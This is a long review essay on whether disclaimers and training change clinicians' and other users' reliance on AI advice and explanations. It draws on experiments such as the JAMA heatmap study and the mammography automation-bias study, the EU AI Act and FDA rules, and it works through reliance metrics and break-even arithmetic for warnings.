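# Do disclaimers and user training change how people rely on AI explanations in high-stakes decisions?

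## What the disclaimers and training are meant to prevent

AI systems that advise doctors, judges and other professionals often explain their output. An explanation here is anything offered as a reason for the output, such as a heatmap over an X-ray, a list of the factors behind a risk score, or a paragraph of reasoning. A good explanation can help a doctor catch a mistake, but it can also make a mistake look well founded. Hospitals, courts and AI companies commonly respond to that danger by trying to change what users do, without changing the AI. They either add a disclaimer saying that the AI may be wrong or train users, with anything from a short video to a course of many hours.

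Disclaimers and training are meant to prevent over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong. Researchers usually discuss it together with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research, from which it passed into medicine. Reliance is behaviour, and it differs from trust, which is what people say about the system. A radiologist can express doubts about a program and still copy its answers. The opposite error is under-reliance, in which a user who is wrong rejects an AI that is right. A warning that frightened doctors into ignoring the AI would end over-reliance, but they would also lose the benefit of its correct answers. The goal is therefore appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and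 one's own judgement when it is wrong.

Most disclaimers and courses concern the AI system as a whole. Few mention its explanations, although these can mislead in ways of their own.

### Kinds of explanation and their faults

Four kinds of AI explanation are common in medicine. A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output, such as a patch of lung on a chest X-ray that the model has labelled as pneumonia. A list of weighted features shows how much each measurement contributed. A sepsis alert, for example, might list a high lactate level and a fast pulse, and show how much each raised the risk score. The third kind presents similar past cases. A program that assesses a skin lesion might display earlier lesions with known diagnoses. The fourth is a written rationale. A chatbot that suggests a blood clot in the lung might cite the patient's swollen calf and recent long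 flight.

Most of the research is on heatmaps and similar methods. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of those studies, 37 used methods that score the importance of regions or features.

Two things can go wrong. The first is that the output is wrong but the explanation looks sound. For example, the chatbot's paragraph about the clot may be accurate in every detail it cites but omit the one finding on the heart tracing that suggests a different diagnosis. A clinician who goes back to the patient and the notes has a fair chance of catching the error. Sánchez thinks it plausible that fluent language makes such errors more persuasive, but found no study that had tested this directly.

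In the other, the explanation is wrong about how the model reached its output. Many explanations are post hoc, meaning that a separate calculation run after the prediction estimates what mattered. Sánchez points out that these estimates do not reproduce the model's internal computation, that small changes to the input can alter them, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A list of features might attribute a score to the lactate level when it actually depended on which ward had ordered the test. The score may still be correct for this patient, in which case re-examining the patient will not reveal the fault, but the model's reliance on the ward can produce a wrong score for a patient from a different one.

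The evidence that such explanations raise trust without helping people tell right outputs from wrong ones is thin. Sánchez grades it only as a "signal", the label for findings that rest on a single study or on weak designs. Still, the difference between a wrong output and an explanation that misrepresents the model matters when drafting a warning. "The AI may be wrong" covers only wrong outputs. A user who heeds it will check the diagnosis but may still treat the heatmap as a true account of the model.

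### Two experiments on wrong advice

Regulators had hoped that explanations would themselves be the safeguard, because they expected doctors who could see why a model reached its answer to be able to spot a bad reason. Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding and colleagues tested this in an experiment that they ran in 2022 and early 2023 and published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

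The clinicians assessed two cases without AI to provide a baseline. In six more, they also saw a model's assessment, and a randomly chosen half of the clinicians saw a heatmap with it. The model was reasonably accurate in three of the six cases. In the other three, the researchers had deliberately biased it, for example to rate pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

| What the clinicians saw | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0% | 95% confidence interval |
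|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. That range includes both no benefit and a recovery of more than half the loss, so the experiment does not prove heatmaps useless, but it does show that they did not recover all of the loss.

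According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians therefore had visible evidence of the problem but did not make use of it. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand what an explanation is communicating. This is an argument for training, but the experiment compared explanations and did not test training or a disclaimer.

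The second experiment offered no such clue. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (*Radiology*, May 2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. The suggested category was always right for the first ten mammograms, but the researchers planted 12 wrong suggestions among the next 40. The experiment tested how the suggested category, rather than any explanation of it, affected the category the radiologists finally chose.

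When the AI's suggestion was correct, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers rated 79.7%, 81.3% and 82.3% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, they rated 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% correctly. Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. Dratsch told the RSNA, the radiological society that publishes the journal, that this was surprising. The 11 inexperienced readers had on average five months of experience reading mammograms, Diagnostic Imaging reported. They were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, the kind of error that sends a healthy woman for further tests.

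Dratsch and colleagues compared readings made with right and wrong suggestions, but included none made without suggestions. The gap of about 60 points in the least experienced group therefore includes both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. Sánchez adds that the system was simulated, that no patient's care depended on the answers, and that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. Radiologists are clearly susceptible to wrong advice, but the study does not show how often it misleads them in routine screening.

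A later review by Ud Din and colleagues found that explanations raised clinicians' trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations reduce uncritical acceptance of wrong outputs. Two reported a benefit, two a harm, one no effect and one a mixed result. In one study that reported a harm, clinicians accepted the AI's output in 86% of the cases it had misclassified. Both studies that reported a benefit used explanations designed to counter over-reliance. The reviewers rated about 60% of the 51 studies at high risk of bias, largely because so few clinicians took part. They also describe a live trial in an emergency department, where 45 physicians received predictions with heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses. Experiments on paper may therefore overstate how much doctors defer to AI at work.

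Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. If that holds, doctors need to know when advice is likely to be bad, and a notice stressing that the adviser is an AI doesn't tell them that.

### From a warning to a changed decision

A warning on a hospital's AI system can prevent a wrong diagnosis only if the user notices it, understands it, believes it, remembers it when a doubtful case arrives, and acts on it, which takes the skill and time to check the system's answer. If any step fails, the warning doesn't change the decision. For example, if four in five users got through each step, only about a third would get through all five.

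Users probably notice a disclaimer easily on the first day. If the text never changes, though, habituation sets in, and they pay less attention to it the more often they see it. Understanding a disclaimer also takes more than reading it. "Outputs may be inaccurate" is clear English, but a clinician cannot tell from it whether to worry about elderly patients, poor images or rare diseases.

Users weigh a warning against their own experience with the system. In the mammography experiment, radiologists in Cologne and elsewhere first saw ten correct suggestions in a row, which established the system's credibility. Any good system does the same for its users every working day. This is a problem for designers of warnings, because as the AI becomes more accurate, the warning becomes less credible and matters in fewer cases.

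Recall is hardest when the AI shows nothing. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. On the cancers that the AI missed, where readers had no suspicious output to question and no explanation to read, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI support.

The last step, acting on the warning, depends on the person and the task. In the mammography experiment, very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others. A marked spot on an image takes a moment to inspect, but Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis argued in prose takes much the same reasoning as working it out from scratch. A junior doctor on a night shift may notice, understand, believe and remember the warning and still be unable to act on it.

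### Who asks for these safeguards

In the European Union, the demand for warnings and training comes mainly from the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital. Three of the Act's articles concern warnings and training.

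Article 4 concerns AI literacy, roughly the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. It has applied to providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only risky ones, since February 2025. The original wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required them to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since 27 July 2026 they must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and a new sentence makes clear that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The compliance guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. That slightly overstates the contrast, since "to their best extent" was already a duty of effort, although the old text did name a level to aim at.

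The current text of the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for a high-risk system to give its expected accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Where applicable, the instructions must also help the deployer interpret the output. This is much more information than "the AI may be wrong". But the instructions go to the deployer, so a hospital's management can have them without anyone on the ward reading them.

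Article 14 covers human oversight and mentions automation bias by name. Providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' capacities and limits, interpret their output correctly and override it. Providers must also enable those people, in the words of the European Commission's *Article 14*, to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

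*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, points out that a legal duty of awareness is difficult to enforce. It also argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. This objection is strong because awareness can change what users understand and perhaps what they believe, but it does not give a doctor with ninety seconds per scan any more time.

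Articles 13 and 14 also do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Annex III systems that reach the market before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Medical devices may face fewer requirements, because the amended Article 2, set out in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, allows the Commission to limit specific requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection.

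American law pursues a similar aim through an exemption. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on that exemption on 6 January 2026, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so the exemption would not cover a chest X-ray model of the kind Jabbour and colleagues used. For other software, the statute, which the FDA (2026) interprets, requires among other conditions that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

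According to a summary by the CITI Program, a provider of research training, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe in plain language the intended patients, the data behind the algorithm, the results of clinical validation and the known limitations. The FDA also considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions generally fails the condition, because clinicians have no time for an independent review. This makes the American guidance more realistic than a duty of awareness, because it allows for emergencies in which a label cannot give clinicians the time they lack.

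### The case for warning and training people

Defenders of these safeguards first point to their low cost. A hospital can add a disclaimer to a screen within a day for almost nothing, even if it can't alter the product's model. They argue that preventing even one serious error in many thousands of cases would justify that cost. Training costs more, but staff need some introduction to a new system anyway.

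They also argue from respect for professional judgement. The clinician has examined the patient, is responsible for the decision and often has information that the model was never given. Warning and training clinicians treats them as capable of weighing advice. Taking the AI away can harm patients too. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. A safeguard that keeps that gain and reduces the errors would be better than a ban.

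Disclaimers and training also serve a duty to disclose limits that clinicians cannot detect at the bedside. Sánchez cites a sepsis model used in hundreds of American hospitals, which an outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found to miss two-thirds of sepsis cases. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they needed someone else to measure the miss rate and tell them. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, argues more broadly in *AI literacy* that people who understand AI can make informed decisions about it and benefit more from it. After the mammography results, Dratsch recommended, among other things, that users learn how the system reasons and feel accountable for their own decisions (Medical Xpress, 2023).

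The argument from disclosure seems to me-free of any serious objection, provided that the disclosure has content.

The other two arguments for warnings, that they are inexpensive and that they respect the user's judgement, are more conditional. The first holds only if a warning does no harm, but a warning can push users to rely too little on the AI, or let an organisation feel that it has dealt with a problem that needed a better interface or more time per case. The second assumes that the AI has not already shaped the user's judgement, but the mammography readers' accuracy varied widely with the suggestion they saw.

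### Protecting the user and protecting the provider

A disclaimer can help the user decide better, or it can help the provider or hospital argue afterwards that the user knew the risk. People confuse these purposes because the same sentence may serve both. A disclaimer meant to improve decisions succeeds only if it changes some of them, whereas having the text on the screen may be enough to support the provider's or hospital's argument.

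A disclaimer's wording often shows whether it is meant to shift responsibility to users or help them catch errors. "Users must independently verify all outputs" makes the doctor responsible for all the checking without indicating where errors are likely. A specific warning, such as "Accuracy is lower on images from portable X-ray machines", is far more useful on the ward, though it exposes the provider to difficult questions. Courts that attach cautions to algorithmic risk scores, as Wisconsin's do, also have to choose between general and specific warnings.

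According to Sánchez, a doctor who follows a wrong AI recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. A general disclaimer does not resolve this dilemma, because it applies equally to correct and wrong recommendations. Sánchez cites an opinion article of September 2026 reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The article advises that clinicians should be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation on grounds other than the fact that the system produced it, and should write the justification down.

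Training has the same dual purpose. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if harm results, and recommends that organisations keep good records of their measures so they can prove compliance at any time. It also recommends regularly evaluating whether the measures have met their goals. An organisation worried mainly about liability will be tempted to keep the records and skip the evaluation, because an attendance list is easier to produce than a count of the wrong outputs that staff caught.

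## Measuring whether people rely on the AI in the right cases

A hospital that has added a disclaimer may ask staff how far they trust the system, because counting the wrong outputs they catch is laborious. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed the measures used in this field in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that most work on AI-assisted decisions had also measured trust, which does not show whether people rely on the AI in the right cases.

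### What a trust rating misses

A trust rating alone can't show whether staff rely on the AI in the right cases. If the average rating falls from 5 to 4 on a seven-point scale after the disclaimer appears, staff may be rejecting more wrong outputs, rejecting more outputs of every kind, or working exactly as before and giving the answer they think management wants. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, write that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

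*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people who saw explanations used an AI's advice differently but reported almost the same trust in it. The 200 participants, recruited online, judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Half also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. Nobody received a warning. Average trust was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them. But when participants had first answered wrongly and the AI was right, those with explanations switched to its answer 38.9% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the others, a difference that a trust survey would have missed.

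Participants who trusted the AI more tended to follow more of its advice, both right and wrong. A trust rating may therefore give some indication of how much people follow the AI, but little indication of whether they follow it in the right cases.

A measure can have "reliance" in its name and still be a rating. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares two decision-support interfaces, uses *intended reliance* to mean participants' stated willingness to rely on a system in later tasks.

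The accuracy of final decisions is a better outcome measure than trust, and 16 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported it. But opposite changes in behaviour can produce the same accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and people who follow half of its recommendations at random, so half of their decisions are right. With one safeguard, people follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With another, they follow 90% and reject only correct ones. Both safeguards raise accuracy to 60%, but only the first group has learned to avoid wrong advice.

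### Answering before and after the advice

To see what the advice changed, researchers need to know what the user would have decided without it. In the two-stage method, the user answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. Researchers analyse only cases in which the user's first answer differs from the AI's, because agreement makes reliance impossible to identify. If a doctor first diagnoses pneumonia, the AI agrees and the doctor keeps that diagnosis, researchers can't tell whose judgement the doctor relied on.

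The mammography experiment did not record radiologists' answers before they saw the AI's, so a radiologist who chose the same wrong category as the AI might have chosen it anyway. Ten of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review count any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, which the two researchers call the traditional view. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues and exclude cases in which the user's first answer already matched the AI's. The choice of measure matters most for hard cases, where users and the AI often make the same mistake.

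However, asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice also prompts them to think. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) acknowledge in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* that this can count as cognitive forcing, a term for designs that make people reason before they accept advice. Answering first may also make people reluctant to change their answer, which Schemmer and colleagues suggest could explain why their participants followed so little of the correct advice. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an image-classification experiment in which people either answered first or saw the advice immediately. Those who answered first followed the AI less and made less accurate final decisions.

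A two-stage trial of a disclaimer therefore tests the disclaimer together with a prompt to think, which a ward may not have. The disclaimer's effect on the ward could be larger, because nothing else there slows people down, or smaller, because people who have not formed their own view have nothing to compare the advice with. Schemmer and colleagues propose estimating first answers from a model of how people decide unaided, but that would also be an approximation.

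The method has nonetheless become standard. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used two or more stages. But 20 studies relied on lay users or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI, so the measures are better established than their results for doctors or judges.

### The shares, the ratio and the weight of advice

Schemmer and colleagues define two measures. The share of right advice followed is the percentage of disputed cases where the AI is right in which the user switches to its answer. The share of wrong advice resisted is the percentage of disputed cases where the AI is wrong in which the user keeps a correct first answer. Subtracting the first share from 100% gives the rate of under-reliance, and subtracting the second from 100% gives the rate of over-reliance.

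Bo and colleagues combine the two shares in the appropriate reliance ratio:

**appropriate reliance ratio = share of right advice followed ÷ share of wrong advice followed**

A ratio of 1 means that users follow the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong, and a higher ratio means they follow it more often when it is right. The figures from the hotel-review experiment give a ratio of about 1.05 without explanations and 1.27 with them. The ratio should always be reported with the two shares behind it, because a user who follows 10% of right advice and 5% of wrong advice has the same ratio, 2, as one who follows 100% and 50%.

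Studies define reliance measures differently, which can change their results. When a question has more than two possible answers, the user and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases when calculating reliance rates, whereas Bo and colleagues count a switch from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance, since the user gained nothing by it. Studies also use different denominators. Suppose the AI is wrong in 20 of 100 disputed cases and users follow it in 12 of those 20. Dividing by the wrong outputs gives an over-reliance rate of 60%, but the formula that Raees and Papangelis give divides by all disputed cases, which gives 12%.

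Many AI systems give a number, such as a 70% risk of pneumonia, and users can move part of the way towards it. Researchers then calculate the weight of advice:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)**

A doctor who first estimates the risk at 30%, sees the AI's estimate of 70% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor kept the first estimate, and 1 means the doctor adopted the AI's.

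To turn these weights into a rate of reliance, researchers have to choose a cut-off. When Bo and colleagues asked people to estimate the number of beans in a jar, people relied on the AI in 79.7% of trials if any noticeable movement towards its figure counted as reliance, but in 32.7% if only near-complete adoption counted. The weights also become unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice, because the denominator is the difference between the two. One participant started at 600, saw advice of 544 and ended at 4,480, which gives a weight of about −69. The researchers excluded such extreme values.

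Numerical advice can be wrong and still worth following. If a jar holds 800 beans, someone who first guessed 300 does better by moving to an AI's wrong estimate of 600. Researchers therefore have to compare the advice with the user's first estimate as well as with the truth.

### Greater caution or better judgement

A warning can reduce over-reliance in two ways. Users may become more cautious and follow less advice, both right and wrong, or they may get better at telling the two apart (discrimination). Only better discrimination improves their ability to choose between the AI's answer and their own.

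Much of the apparent success in experiments comes from people becoming more cautious about AI advice in general, including correct advice. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI playing devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an experiment with 126 people classifying images, found that explanations shown with confidence scores helped participants resist wrong advice but made them follow correct advice less often. Bo and colleagues likewise found that their safeguards, including a general disclaimer, mostly reduced over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance.

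An invented example shows why the difference matters. Users and the AI disagree on 100 cases. The AI is right in 80, and the user's first answer is right in the other 20. Without a warning, users follow the AI in 60 of the 80 cases and 12 of the 20. They finish with 68 right answers, 60 from following right advice and 8 from resisting wrong advice. With a warning, they follow the AI a quarter less often in both groups of cases.

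| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 60 of 80 (75%) | 45 of 80 (56%) |
| Wrong advice followed (over-reliance) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Right final answers | 68 | 56 |

Over-reliance has fallen by 15 percentage points, but users are no better at telling when the AI is wrong, and they make 12 more mistakes. If the warning had made them follow wrong advice less often, in 9 cases instead of 12, without changing how often they followed correct advice, they would have had 71 right answers and a ratio of 1.67.

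An evaluation that measures only over-reliance cannot distinguish these two warnings. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 studies measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance. Four of the 13 reported neither under-reliance nor the share of correct advice that users followed. Two figures can help expose the problem. For cases where users initially disagree with the AI, *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports how often they switch to its answer and how accurate their final answers are. In the example, switching falls from 72% to 54% and accuracy from 68% to 56%.

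*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two causes of lost performance. It compares users with an ideal decision-maker who uses the available information as well as possible. It then calculates how well that decision-maker would do if restricted to following the AI as often as the users did. The resulting drop in performance is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the restricted ideal and the real users is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

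Suppose, for simplicity, that the ideal decision-maker in the example could always recognise right advice and so answer all 100 cases correctly. Before the warning, users follow the AI 72 times. An ideal decision-maker who also followed it 72 times would get 92 cases right. The reliance loss is therefore 8 answers (100 minus 92), and the discrimination loss is 24 (92 minus the users' 68). Users accept 60% of the wrong advice, but overall they follow the AI too little, 72 times when it is right 80 times. The warning makes them follow it even less, so the reliance loss grows from 8 answers to 26. This outweighs the fall in the discrimination loss from 24 to 18.

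Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not helped the participants who saw them, and the original researchers suspected over-reliance was the reason. Participants did follow the AI somewhat too often, but correcting that alone would have gained them very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a warning to be more careful would have addressed the smaller problem.

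### The break-even point

Whether a cautionary warning raises or lowers accuracy depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the user. Call that share *p*, and assume that in the remaining disputed cases the user's first answer is right. In the example, the warning lowers the share of right advice followed by 18.75 points, from 75% to 56.25%, and the share of wrong advice followed by 15 points. Per disputed case, it therefore costs 0.1875 × *p* right answers and gains 0.15 × (1 − *p*). It helps only if

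**0.15 × (1 − *p*) > 0.1875 × *p*, which means *p* < 0.15 ÷ 0.3375 ≈ 0.44.**

So this warning improves accuracy only if the AI is right in fewer than about 44% of disputed cases. In the example, the AI is right in 80% of them, and the warning leads to 3 more correct answers where the AI is wrong and 15 fewer where it is right.

A warning that cuts all following by a tenth has the same break-even share as one that cuts it by half, because the size of the cut changes both sides of the inequality by the same proportion. The break-even share equals 1 ÷ (1 + the appropriate reliance ratio). It is 50% for users who cannot tell right advice from wrong, whose ratio is 1, and 25% for users with a ratio of 3. People who are already better at choosing when to follow the AI therefore gain less from being told to follow it less.

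Schoeffer and colleagues reach a matching result for yes-or-no decisions by users who cannot tell right advice from wrong. If the AI is right more than half the time, these users' accuracy rises steadily as they follow more of its advice. For example, if the AI is right 70% of the time, users who follow 70% of its advice can expect to be right 58% of the time. If a warning leads them to follow only 50% of it, they can expect to be right 50% of the time.

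The AI's accuracy in cases where the user disagrees with it can be far from its overall accuracy. For example, an AI might answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the user's. It would then be right in about 69% of its disagreements with a junior doctor who is right 80% of the time, but in about 32% of its disagreements with a specialist who is right 95% of the time. If both doctors had a ratio of 1.25, the same warning would make the junior doctor less accurate and the specialist more accurate.

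In practice, users and the AI make some of the same mistakes, because a blurred scan is hard for both. However much their mistakes overlap, if the AI is more accurate overall than the user on a yes-or-no question, it is right in more than half of the cases where they disagree. If all errors are equally harmful, making users more cautious in general therefore helps only those who are already more accurate than the AI, unless users follow wrong advice more readily than right advice. Hospitals rarely have these more accurate users in mind when they put up a warning.

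### When errors have unequal costs

So far every mistake has counted the same. In the example, the warning prevents three cases of following wrong advice and causes 15 of rejecting right advice. It is still worth having if following wrong advice does more than five times as much harm as rejecting right advice. In general, the ratio of the two harms must exceed the appropriate reliance ratio × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), which here is 1.25 × 4 = 5.

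Some medical decisions easily pass that test. For example, an AI might advise which patients with a head injury can go home without a scan. A doctor who follows wrong advice may send home someone with bleeding in the brain, whereas rejecting correct advice leads to an unnecessary scan. Even a crude warning that makes doctors follow this advice less often could be justified.

The risks are reversed when the AI flags a possible cancer that the doctor has not seen. Rejecting a correct flag can mean a missed cancer, while following a wrong one usually means another test. A breast-screening system gives both kinds of advice, since it marks some images as suspicious and others as normal. The disclaimer "The AI may be wrong" discourages doctors from following either kind. A notice that a normal result does not rule out cancer limits the caution to normal results, which are dangerous to follow when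 they are wrong.

Over-reliance may deserve extra weight for reasons beyond the harm to one patient. Schemmer and colleagues see an ethical difference between a doctor who could not have solved a case alone and one who gave up a right answer on an AI's advice. A faulty model can also repeat an error in every hospital that uses it, whereas doctors working separately are less likely to all make the same mistake. Bo and colleagues stress accountability in medicine and law, where unchecked errors can do extreme damage, but they also expect that avoiding under-reliance may take priority as AI overtakes human ability. The example supports this, because if the AI were right in 95 of the 100 disputed cases, following wrong advice would have to be almost 24 times as harmful before the same caution was worthwhile.

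Standard scores do not always capture such judgements. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest the F0.5 score, which penalises following wrong advice more heavily than rejecting right advice. For the disputed cases in the example, the score falls from about 0.82 to 0.76 with the warning, and it would fall however heavily it penalised following wrong advice. It depends on the proportion of followed advice that was right, which stays at 83% when people follow right and wrong advice less by the same proportion, and on the share of right advice followed, which falls. It leaves out cases where people reject wrong advice. Guo and colleagues' method avoids this by assigning a payoff to each outcome, so that a missed bleed can count as much worse than an unnecessary scan. Someone still has to set the payoffs, preferably before seeing the results, because a large enough penalty for following wrong advice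 can make almost any fall in over-reliance look worthwhile.

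## Writing a general disclaimer: what "AI can make mistakes" does

The best-known general disclaimer is OpenAI's "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The wording fits any output, but it leaves users to work out which information is important and how to check it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on people who use AI to complete tasks. They concluded that general warnings are among the easiest safeguards for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects.

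Most of the experiments on fixed warnings fit that conclusion. The main exception is an experiment in which a one-sentence warning seems to have helped people choose when to follow the AI.

### One sentence, two tasks

Bo and colleagues used four problems in a study of 400 American crowd workers. Two were logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, each with five possible answers. The other two asked participants to estimate how many items were in a photographed jar, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and then answered again, with a small bonus for good answers. All the advice included a written rationale, and about half of it was bad.

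For about a quarter of the participants, the researchers ended every piece of advice with the same reminder: "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The stated reason was that the chatbot might not know the full context. This is an odd disclaimer because it never says that the AI may be wrong, and its reason for checking hardly applies to a logic question, which contains all the context there is. It does, however, begin with an instruction.

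Bo and colleagues tried two other changes to the advice, each on a separate group. One was to highlight in red or pink the words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability. The other was to give the argument for an answer without the answer itself, so that participants had to work out what the AI was recommending. The control group saw only the advice and its rationale. On the logic questions, the four groups behaved as follows in disputed cases:

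| Version of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and rationale only | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With the disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 (p = 0.04) |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 (p = 0.2) |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 (p = 0.09) |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference from the control group at least this large if the change to the advice had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

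Highlighting words and leaving the answer implicit each made people follow wrong advice significantly less often. Both also made people follow right advice less often, but not significantly. If the changes from highlighting are real, it would raise accuracy only if the AI was right in fewer than about 56% of disputed cases. Even that threshold is too high, because the calculation assumes that people who resist wrong advice already have the right answer, whereas these participants had it only 36% of the time before they saw any advice.

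With the disclaimer, people followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, as expected if they had become better at telling the two apart. Neither of the other changes produced this pattern.

The result is fragile, though. Neither change is statistically significant alone (p = 0.2 for right advice, and 0.05, just short of the threshold, for wrong advice). Each group produced only about 170 disputed answers, so the disclaimer group followed wrong advice on roughly a dozen fewer answers. Bo and colleagues also compared the ratio with the control group's twelve times, once per intervention on the logic questions and at three cut-offs per intervention on the jars. If no intervention had any effect, twelve independent comparisons would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 46% of the time. These comparisons overlap, which lowers that figure, but one significant result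 in twelve is still weak evidence.

In the jar task, the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio at any cut-off. At the middle one, which counts people as relying on the AI if they moved more than halfway to its figure, the ratio rose from 1.32 to 1.38 (p = 0.4). Participants gave the advice less weight (p = 0.03), and they adopted unhelpful figures almost completely in 21% of cases, compared with 32% in the control group (p = 0.02). The disclaimer seems to have made them more cautious in general, because they also adopted fewer of the helpful figures (39% compared with 47%), though this drop was not significant.

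The other two changes did no better on this task. Participants who had to finish the AI's calculation themselves often ignored it. They moved towards helpful figures in 67% of cases, compared with 91% in the control group. Highlighting made people reluctant to adopt even good figures in full.

It is unclear from the experiment why the disclaimer worked better on logic questions. It may be because people can check a logic answer by rereading the question. They can't count the hidden beans in a photograph, so if they are told to verify an estimate, all they can do is trust it less.

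None of the changes significantly affected the accuracy of final answers on either task. Across all groups, participants raised their score on the logic questions from 36.0% to 46.1% after seeing the advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it. The ratio can improve without accuracy improving, because someone who rejects the AI's wrong answer may keep a wrong answer of their own. Bo and colleagues count that as a good decision about reliance, though in a hospital the diagnosis would still be wrong.

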